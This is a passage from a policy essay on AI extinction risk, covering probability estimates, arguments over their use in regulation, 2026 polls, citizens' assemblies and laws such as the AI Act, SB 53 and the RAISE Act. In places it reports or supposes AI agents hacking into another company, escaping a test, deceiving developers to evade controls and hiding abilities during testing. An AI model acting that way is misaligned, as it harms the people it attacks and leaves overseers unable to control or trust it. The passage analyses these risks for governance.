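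The average of such results can mislead. In the table it is 0.8 per cent, but there is a 3 in 4 chance that the risk is 0.025 per cent. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a forecasting contest, argues that this is typical when the conditional probabilities are uncertain by orders of magnitude. Bates puts the best estimate of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 per cent but prefers to present the whole distribution. The average is still the right number for someone who must make a single decision immediately and wants to minimize expected deaths. The distribution shows how much a decision-maker might gain by first finding out whether the risk is high or low.

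### What the models leave out

Jackson and colleagues explain why this method suits AI less well than reactors. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor fails, but a general-purpose AI system operates in open-ended settings, its reasoning is opaque, and its errors can look like correct answers. Most work on AI catastrophes is still qualitative and offers few ways to assign probabilities to scenarios, and experts find it hard to supply the well-calibrated figures that a Bayesian network needs. Jackson and colleagues also consider only cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some kinds of loss of control. Even a good model of these could stop at the attack, without estimating whether anyone would survive.

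No analyst can give a probability to a harm that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. The paper proposes that teams of scenario writers keep imagining new catastrophes, while separate teams of insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. American terrorism insurers already do part of this. The government has asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across Atlanta, and it specified the street corner, time and wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues expect the procedure to restrain excessive pessimism too, since underwriters can give implausible scenarios a low probability. They don't claim it removes the uncertainty, because nobody knows how many scenarios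 are still missing.

Modelling extinction as a chain of events can also misrepresent slower dangers. In one philosophical model, humanity survives if any one of four things happens: technical limits stop dangerous AI, societies ban it, its goals turn out to be harmless, or people oversee it safely. Extinction requires all four to fail. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh objects that a technical limit doesn't end the danger when the risk accumulates through widespread use of AI. Systems within that limit could still weaken connected institutions until some shock brought them down.

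### When the safety argument is wrong

A developer's safety case might conclude that a model is extremely unlikely to cause extinction. That conclusion assumes the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, in their 2010 paper *Probing the Improbable*, wrote the total probability of a disaster X as

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a sound argument would imply a risk of 1 in a million, there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, and in that case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The total is

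0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011,

or about 1 in 91,000, which is 11 times the figure in the safety case. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. If the developer refined the argument until it implied a risk of 1 in a billion, the total would still be about 1 in 100,000. A second argument that was equally likely to be flawed, but for unrelated reasons, would help much more. Both would be flawed only once in 10,000 times, and the total would fall to about 1.1 in a million. This is why it mattered that the defenders of particle colliders had both a theoretical argument and one from cosmic rays.

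The formula also moderates confident predictions of disaster. If an argument implies a 95 per cent chance of extinction but has a 30 per cent chance of being flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is 5 per cent, the overall risk is 68 per cent. The two extra inputs are guesses, however, because, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong or what the risk would then be. Still, a regulator who asks for them can at least see whether a claimed risk of 1 in a million depends on the argument being almost certainly sound.

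### The case against using these probabilities in policy

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using the current estimates to justify restrictions on AI, though they have no objection in principle to giving probabilities to unique events. Their argument has six premises.

1. A government that restricts people's freedom at significant cost owes them a justification, and beliefs that reasonable people can reject aren't enough.
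2. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by pointing to similar past events, deriving it from a theory, or asking for trust in the forecaster's judgement.
3. No past events are similar enough. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution reveal nothing about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.
4. No adequate theory exists, because the unknowns concern technology and politics, not a physical system like an asteroid's orbit.
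5. Track records can't show whose judgement to trust. Imagine two forecasters, one who knows the true probability of every event and one who knows it too but never answers below 1 per cent. With a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.
6. Combining many judgements doesn't help if they share a bias, and the bias is probably upwards. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and some scoring methods punish underestimates of rare events much more than overestimates.

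They conclude that governments should reject policies that depend on a high estimate, such as restrictions on AI development, and choose ones that would help even if the risk were negligible.

The fifth premise is strongest for risks far below 1 per cent. It matters less when the dispute is between 1 per cent and 20 per cent, because a few dozen forecasts would be enough to show that a forecaster regularly said 20 per cent when the true probability was 1 per cent. But those forecasts would have to be about similar events, so the third premise applies again.

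Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, a reply published by Lawfare, disputes the first premise. He argues that much existing law would be invalid if governments could act only on beliefs that no reasonable person rejects. Governments already regulate in areas such as climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities. When a technology carries a non-trivial but uncertain risk of catastrophe, he recommends "maximin", choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He also disputes the third premise. He argues that analysts can use AI's progress in narrower tasks to estimate the chance of superhuman AI, present failures to estimate the chance of misaligned goals, and the effects of humans and invasive species on other animals to estimate the chance of extinction. They can then multiply the three estimates.

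Tokson is right that regulators needn't wait for a precise probability, but his multiplication gives only an imprecise one. Each comparison suggests that something is possible but not how likely it is, and the product changes if the steps depend on one another. Maximin can't rank policies here, because extinction is a possible outcome of every policy, including a ban on AI, so the worst cases are equally bad. Choosing between policies therefore requires at least a rough comparison of how likely extinction is under each. Vredenburgh adds that precautionary rules can lead to different choices depending on how many decisions officials consider together. One more model may add too little risk to justify caution, even if the whole series of models adds a great deal.

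The first premise also applies to AI developers, who impose a risk on people who could reasonably refuse it and owe those people a justification too. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict AI, but they don't show why only that side should bear it. Their prediction that restrictions would probably increase extinction risk is also the kind of judgement they tell governments to distrust. Similarly, one reader of their essay asked why good policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk turns out to be high.

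### Decisions that survive a wide range

Even if a government can only estimate AI's extinction risk as between 0.1 and 20 per cent, some decisions are the same at both ends of the range. The table applies the standards from the two preceding sections to this range, which it treats as the total risk up to 2100 for the yearly limits and as the one-off risk of launching an advanced AI for the other rows.

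| Decision | At 0.1% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Spend $10 billion to remove a fiftieth of the risk | Yes | Yes |
| Find that AI breaches a limit of 1 in 800,000 a year | Yes | Yes |
| Find that AI breaches a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year | No | Yes |
| Launch now, if the highest acceptable risk is 4.9% | Yes | No |
| Delay a year to remove a fifth of the risk, counting only people now alive | No | Yes |
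| The same delay, counting future generations equally | Yes | Yes |

Cheap precautions pass easily, and so does research into the size of the risk, which might show that a launch was safe enough. The last two rows show that a moral disagreement about future people can matter more than a 200-fold disagreement about the probability.

Policies that make sense at both ends of the range may still be far from enough at the upper end. A reporting requirement costs little and would be sensible at 0.1 per cent, but a government that believed in 20 per cent would want to do much more. Even then, it's easier to judge whether a policy raises or lowers the risk than how large the risk is. Both the optimists and the pessimists among FRI's forecasters agreed that slower progress in AI would make a catastrophe significantly less likely, and each group's estimates roughly doubled when it assumed rapid progress.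 Saeri and colleagues' experts expected practical, cost-effective precautions to cut the chance that dangerous capabilities cause a catastrophe from 21.5 to 12 per cent. These are still judgements, but they are about what a policy would change, which a single probability of extinction doesn't show.

An immediate launch, a long delay or a ban can't be justified at both 0.1 and 20 per cent unless people first agree on a very strict or very lenient standard. Averaging the two estimates doesn't resolve this, because the result depends on the kind of average. The ordinary average is about 10 per cent, while the geometric average, which forecasters often use for numbers of very different sizes, is 1.4 per cent. A cutoff of 4.9 per cent would forbid the launch under the ordinary average but allow it under the geometric one.

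## Public opinion and public deliberation on extinction risk

When estimates of extinction risk range from 0.1 to 20 per cent, experts can't settle the largest decisions about AI alone. The public can take part by consenting to a risk, setting priorities and checking experts.

### Consent, priorities and checks

When people consent to a risk, they decide that the benefit is worth a given chance of death. An engineer may know that chance better than they do, but not how much the benefit is worth to them. A vote cannot produce the kind of consent a patient gives before surgery, because people who vote against the risk have to bear it too. It can only authorize a government to accept the risk, and only on behalf of its own citizens.

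People set priorities when they decide how much attention and money extinction risk should get compared with jobs, privacy or competition with China. Someone can refuse to accept a risk and still think the government has more urgent problems.

Checking experts' work takes less knowledge than doing it. A juror who couldn't analyse a DNA sample can still notice when an expert witness avoids a question. Similarly, citizens can ask an AI developer's analysts who pays them, which assumptions matter most and what evidence would change their minds.

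### Cremer and Kemp's case for democracy

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp argue that a small, like-minded field has defined both the risk of extinction and the remedies for it. Most of its scholars work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires fund much of the research. Governments and the United Nations have begun to adopt its ideas. Its most influential texts combine longtermism with two less common beliefs, total utilitarianism and transhumanism. Total utilitarians want to maximize the sum of well-being, which favours creating as many happy people as possible. Transhumanists see great value in making humans longer-lived and more intelligent. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader group of theories that includes utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unrepresentative belief may be true,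 but they think it reckless to rely on one alone when the whole species is at stake.

Cremer and Kemp argue that these beliefs also affect the remedies. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord ranked AI as the largest contributor to existential risk this century, yet he recommended research on making advanced AI safe rather than delaying or stopping it. Cremer and Kemp suspect that such advice rests on an unstated assumption that nobody can stop a powerful technology. As a counterexample, they cite a 1976 treaty against the hostile use of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research on it. Their criticism fits the field less well now. Bengio and colleagues want governments to be ready to halt AI development. Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* reports that more than 1,200 employees of American laboratories called for a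 slowdown in July 2026.

Cremer and Kemp also warn of "response risk", the danger that measures against a catastrophe do harm themselves. Governments have often used security threats to claim emergency powers and then kept those powers, and the threat of extinction could justify more than any other. Fear of a sudden nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. Bostrom has suggested that if someone invented a technology that would destroy civilization by default, survival might require everyone to wear cameras and microphones that officials monitor. Cremer and Kemp think an aspiring autocrat could easily use such a proposal, and they see little evidence that mass surveillance works even against terrorism.

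Some advocates of public deliberation on extinction risk want researchers to study how likely extinction is separately from how bad it would be, to state their moral assumptions openly, and to recruit people with different values and backgrounds. They also want surveys of the public, and assemblies in which citizens from around the world discuss the futures they prefer. Policy recommendations would go through these assemblies and then need approval from a wider group of ordinary citizens.

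One argument for involving the public is that democracies make better decisions. Its proponents cite the social scientists Lu Hong and Scott Page, who found that a diverse group of problem solvers can be more accurate than a uniform one even if its members are individually less accurate. But in Hong and Page's model, everyone recognizes a better answer once someone proposes it. With extinction risk, people can't test the answers, so a diverse group may produce more ideas without knowing which one is right.

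### When errors cannot be corrected

A defender of expert judgment can reply that democracies do well mainly because they correct their mistakes. Democracies prevent famines, as Cremer and Kemp point out, but voters can see hunger spreading and remove a government that ignores it. Extinction might come without a visible warning and would leave no voters. On this view, the people who understand the technology should make any decision that has to be right the first time.

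The case for deferring to experts is strong on technical questions, such as whether an AI system is hiding its abilities during a test. It is weaker on how much risk to accept, because that depends on values. Experts, like the public, have no past human extinction to learn from, and many of them work for companies that profit from developing AI.

The irreversibility of extinction could be a reason to require approval from both independent experts and a public body. Developers would launch a dangerous system only if the experts judged that it met a limit the public body had approved. If either group wrongly refused, the launch would be delayed, but the other group could argue for it later. If either wrongly approved, the other might still prevent a disaster. This matches Cremer and Kemp's description of democracy as a fail-safe. Requiring both approvals needn't slow an emergency response,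 since a legislature could set the limit in advance and let a regulator stop a system within hours.

### Recent polls on extinction and regulation

In 2026, three polls asked Americans about extinction. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports on one from early summer. The British firm Public First ran another for Politico, and The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) includes its American results. The third appears in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차* gives its sample and dates. The table paraphrases the questions.

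| Poll | Americans surveyed | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May 29–June 3 | 3,008 registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| Politico, September 13–15 | 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac, September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |

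Public First put the same questions to more than 2,000 adults in each of five other countries: Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), 55 to 65 per cent of respondents in each of the six countries saw at least a moderate risk, and 22 to 33 per cent considered it very low or absent. These countries contain only about 8 per cent of the world's population, so the poll does not show what most of the people at risk think.

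Most Americans also want more regulation. In a Quinnipiac University Poll survey, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

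Fewer pollsters have asked about superintelligence. For the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a polling firm surveyed 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. The institute announced that 64 per cent wanted superhuman AI either never developed or not developed until it was proven safe and controllable. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence, so its questions deserve a close reading, but the results should not be dismissed, since they resemble those of polls by universities and news organizations.

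### What the polls cannot prove

Poll results on extinction differ mainly because the questions differ. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent could tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely, tell Politico that the risk is moderate, and tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, without contradicting herself. These answers can't be converted into probabilities, and even if they could, they wouldn't be evidence about AI. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* comments that majority opinion isn't a good proxy for reality on this issue.

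Questions about the pace of development show a similar effect. The table adds the Associated Press poll and a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, described in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Quinnipiac's full results on pace come from El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

| Poll | Choices and answers |
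|---|---|
| Politico | Pause 48%, continue 31%, don't know 22% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Slowing down would be good 55%, bad 13%, the rest unsure or no answer |
| Associated Press | AI is developing too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Quinnipiac | Stop until safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47%, keep the current pace 14%, speed up 5% |

Politico's poll let respondents choose only between pausing and continuing AI development, and nearly half chose to pause. Quinnipiac's poll also offered the option of slowing down, which 47 per cent chose, while 30 per cent wanted to stop. Each of Politico's options came with a reason. According to Irtafax, the option to pause included the view that AI is already advanced enough, and the option to continue included the hope of significant benefits. Neither option fitted someone who wanted better AI eventually, but only after a pause for safety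 research.

People may also want things that conflict. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 2,051 adults taken September 16–18, Americans wanted both to slow AI down without stopping it and to stay ahead of China. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent thought safe development mattered more than staying ahead of the rest of the world, but the question didn't require them to give up the lead. Public First asked people in France whether they would accept falling behind in return for safer AI, and 42.6 per cent said they would while 40.2 per cent said they would not, according to Clubic.

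The polls are also weak evidence of how hard people would push for action. Only 6 per cent of the voters in The Argument's poll listed AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction was likely, or 25 per cent of all voters polled, left AI off that list. They may still care about the risk, despite the headline's claim that they "don't care". Problems like rent and hospital bills can easily fill two places, and some people may see no point in ranking a danger they can't affect. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who brought up the *Terminator* films, told the Los Angeles Times, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Even so, legislators probably lose few votes by ignoring extinction risk. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll for The Argument, worries that only a crisis would make voters care more.

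### How much risk would people accept?

None of the questions above was about the highest probability of extinction people would tolerate, which a government would need to know to set a limit. The 86 per cent who support safety standards haven't said how strict the standards should be. The Survey Assessing Risks from AI, which Australian researchers ran in early 2024, found wide agreement that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. That is a reason for a government to act, but people could agree that prevention is a priority whether they would accept a risk of 1 per cent or none at all.

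Wording a better question would be hard, because people react differently to the same risk depending on how the number is expressed. They may find a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year acceptable but not a risk of 1 per cent over a century, although the two are almost the same. Researchers could show respondents both versions and ask them to reconcile their answers. They could also offer choices closer to real decisions, such as whether to delay a cure for cancer by ten years to lower extinction risk from 2 per cent to 1 per cent.

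Setting a limit on extinction risk from public opinion requires combining people's answers about how much risk they would accept. Suppose a third of people would accept no risk, a third would accept 1 in a million, and a third would accept 1 per cent. The average is about 0.33 per cent, and almost all of it comes from the most tolerant third. The median is 1 in a million, over 3,000 times lower. The median is the better choice for a democracy because two thirds of the public would consider the average too dangerous, although it would still expose a third of people to a risk they reject entirely.

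### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics fear that extinction warnings distract from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits, and then measured their concerns. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern throughout.

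This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among the dangers of AI. It is weaker evidence about politics, because parliaments have limited time and research funders have limited budgets. Still, the 2026 polls fit the finding. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52 per cent of people were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent were more worried about autonomous AI agents.

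Earlier studies tested whether the media could make people aware of the risk. In 2022 and 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, had participants list likely causes of human extinction, showed them an article or video about AI, and then asked them again. More of them named AI the second time. But participants could easily guess what the researchers hoped to hear, and the result doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

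### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, millions of people read such a warning outside any experiment. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence, and wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" by 2030. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, the post drew more than 125 million views. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left before any of his shares vested, so he had no financial interest in making its products sound powerful.

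Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon, and his reply may have mattered as much as Coxon's post. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger admitted Anthropic has no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. But International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes Coxon as saying that current models carry no risk of extinction, and Hubinger said much the same. Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He feared that the pressure to win would lead companies to skip steps in overseeing their models, and he suggested a temporary ban on making them more capable.

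Politicians and executives responded within days. According to The Blaze, the warnings from Coxon and other current and former staff prompted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to call for a slowdown. On September 14, President Trump called the risk of extinction from AI a hoax. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, supported slowing down. The French developer Mistral accused OpenAI and Anthropic of exploiting recent safety incidents to promote rules that would stifle competition. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports that US Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the public had had virtually no input.

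Coxon's resignation seems to have changed what people discussed more than what they believed. By September 20, 69 per cent of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. But the share who saw AI as bad for society had risen only from 36 per cent in August to 39, a change small enough to be sampling error. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 53 per cent told Quinnipiac in late September that AI would do them more harm than good, compared with 55 per cent in March. Americans already wanted to slow AI down well before the resignation. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* describes a 2023 poll of 1,001 people in which 72 per cent of voters favoured slowing down and 8 per cent favoured speeding up.

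These polls also cannot separate Coxon's influence from that of other events, including the disclosure over the summer that OpenAI's agents had hacked into another company. His post did help the public check the experts by letting them compare companies' official statements with what their staff believed. In France, 49.2 per cent of respondents thought that laboratory employees who warn of extinction sincerely believe it, and 25.4 per cent considered the warnings marketing, according to Clubic.

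### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

Polls record what people think before they have had much reason to study a subject, while the organizers of a citizens' assembly try to find out what people would decide after studying it. Assemblies usually run in four stages.

1. Selection. The organizers invite thousands of randomly chosen people. From those who accept, they draw a group, often of 50 to 150, that matches the population in age, sex, education and region.
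2. Briefing. Members receive written material and question experts who disagree with one another.
3. Discussion. They talk in small groups, with facilitators who keep a few confident speakers from dominating.
4. Vote. They draft recommendations and vote on them.

A deliberative poll is similar, but participants answer the same questionnaire before and after the discussion instead of agreeing on recommendations. The change in their answers shows the effect of learning about the subject and talking it over. Either method can go wrong if the organizers choose the experts badly. Most people also decline the invitation, so the group may match the population in age and education but be unusually interested in politics.

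Governments and companies have tried such methods on AI, but with different questions. Around Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the campaign group Connected by Data took 11 members of the public to events outside the official meeting. The group of 11 recommended, among other things, a global body to govern AI that included citizens, but the governments at the summit had no obligation to respond. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University held a deliberative poll with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States about how chatbots should behave, for instance when they give advice. Meta chose the topic and was free to ignore the results.

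Belgium's foreign ministry convened 60 randomly selected people over three weekends in early 2024 to discuss AI policy in the European Union. They finished in April, too late to influence the AI Act, which the European Parliament had passed a month earlier. None of these three groups was asked to decide what probability of extinction to accept.

A government may drop or weaken an assembly's proposals even when it asked for them. Cremer and Kemp point to climate assemblies that recommended sweeping changes, including laws against ecocide, the large-scale destruction of nature. In France, President Macron promised to pass on 150 citizens' proposals "without filter", but his government then dropped or weakened many of them, including the one on ecocide. A legislature that convened an assembly on extinction risk could make its advice harder to disregard by promising in advance to vote on the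 recommended limit and to explain any departure from it.

A national citizens' assembly could not consent to extinction risk on behalf of the rest of the world, and a global one would have little power over AI developers. If organizers of a global assembly filled 100 seats in proportion to population, about 18 members would come from India and four from the United States. Most of the leading AI companies are based in the United States, and its government could ignore the assembly's conclusions.

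## Laws and commitments aimed at catastrophic AI risk

If citizens chose a limit on extinction risk, it would need to be backed by law, and no legislature has enacted such a law. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws aimed at catastrophic risk, and six American companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026. These measures mostly let each developer set its own risk limit and then try to hold it to that limit.

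### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act (2024) places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Developers have had to follow these duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Act defines systemic risk broadly, as the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and sets no minimum number of deaths. Developers must test these models, and the tests must include attempts to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

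The Commission's AI Office checks compliance and can evaluate a model itself. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can also ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. None of the American measures gives officials a comparable power. But the Commission's power extends only to the European market, so it would not prevent an American company from training the same model at home and using it internally.

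The Act mentions loss of control only in its preamble. A Code of Practice from July 2025, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the Act, gives more detail. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which the Code describes as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They must also write criteria for acceptable risk and not proceed with a model that fails them. The AI Office can object to lax criteria, but the Code doesn't specify an acceptable probability of harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, so Meta must show compliance another way.

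### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a risk of harm above the law's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage counts as catastrophic only if it arises from one of three things:

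- a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a model that carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

The law requires developers to report any loss of control that kills or injures someone. Their published frameworks must also cover models that get around oversight while the company uses them internally. An escape without casualties is the kind of early evidence a government would most want, but developers may not have to report one. If an AI agent escaped from a test and broke into another company's network, injuring nobody and doing modest damage, its developer would probably have to report this only if the agent had deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

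Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a developer that writes down an exact limit can be penalized for exceeding it. A developer may also loosen its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The $1 million maximum is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company with these duties. By comparison, the European Union could fine a company €1.5 billion on a turnover of €50 billion, or 3 per cent.

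Detecting a violation is harder than punishing it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law's own whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who trains models would have to rely mainly on California's general whistleblower law.

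California nearly adopted something closer to a limit in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that carried an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling mass casualties or comparable harm. It did not define "unreasonable" as a probability, but a court could have ruled that a developer's own limit was too high. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes SB 53 as the weaker sequel, under which a court can decide only whether the developer kept to its own limit.

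### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through a similar change. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that it be amended. The amendments removed the ban and brought the text close to SB 53. The act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is still somewhat stricter than SB 53. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

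### Rules for auditors who need not be hired

In September 2026 California enacted two further laws about the people who audit AI systems. The first gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to draw up criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). They may charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. The second law sets up a public register of auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that AI developers need to comply with state law. Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration, and the agency can refer them to the Attorney General.

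Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. SB 813 explicitly rules out such a requirement, and a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the law a voluntary framework. Legislators also loosened the rules on auditor independence. An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final version's ban on seeking or accepting one applies only during the audit.

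Independent investigation of AI companies is difficult to achieve even when everyone wants it. The non-profit METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on Sen. Jerry McNerney's website, the investigation used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. An investigator who needs a frontier model to read thousands of agents' messages can get one from only a few suppliers, most of which are companies it might have to investigate. This doesn't show that METR's findings were biased.

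### The White House Accord

In the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, each signatory promises to monitor its models, to have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that monitoring, and to appoint an independent board committee to oversee the work. The harms it lists are cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. It addresses loss of control only indirectly, through promises to monitor whether models are aligned with human intentions and to keep them from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended the ceremony without signing.

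PYMNTS points out that a company faces no penalty for breaking these promises and need not publish its auditor's findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the signatories have no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. They have agreed to develop shared standards, which could later become law.

According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), a White House task force oversees the Accord and adopted its charter in October. On December 3, its members and the companies agreed on dates, which CNA lists. By the end of 2026, the companies should have hired their auditors, formed an internal team and announced a process for keeping their models out of systems they should not enter. In weaker wording than for the other steps, the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet to review compliance by January 31, 2027, when the minimum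 standards are due. The first audits will therefore begin a year before California has to publish its criteria for a competent auditor, and two years before its register is due.

The table compares the measures. None of them states a probability of catastrophe, let alone extinction, that developers must not exceed.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Who checks | Heaviest penalty | Who sets the limit on risk |
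|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁵ operations | AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer, but the AI Office can object |
| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | The developer |
| RAISE Act | Much the same developers as SB 53 | State oversight office and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million | The developer |
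| SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | Government Operations Agency | Loss of designation or registration, referral to the Attorney General | No one |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | Auditors the companies hire | None | The developer |

### Disclosure

All the American laws in the table rely on disclosure, which lowers extinction risk only if someone learns of the danger in time, understands it and has the power to act. Customers may then leave a reckless developer, investors may demand changes, and legislators may write stricter rules.

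SB 53's main weakness is that it doesn't let officials order a halt when a developer reports a catastrophic risk. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries may contain the most alarming information the state ever receives, since a company's strongest model is often one it has not released. The law exempts them from public records requests, so customers and voters won't see them. There is good reason to keep them secret, because a detailed account of a model's dangers could help someone exploit them. But if a government keeps such reports from the public, it needs the authority to act on them itself.

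### Licensing

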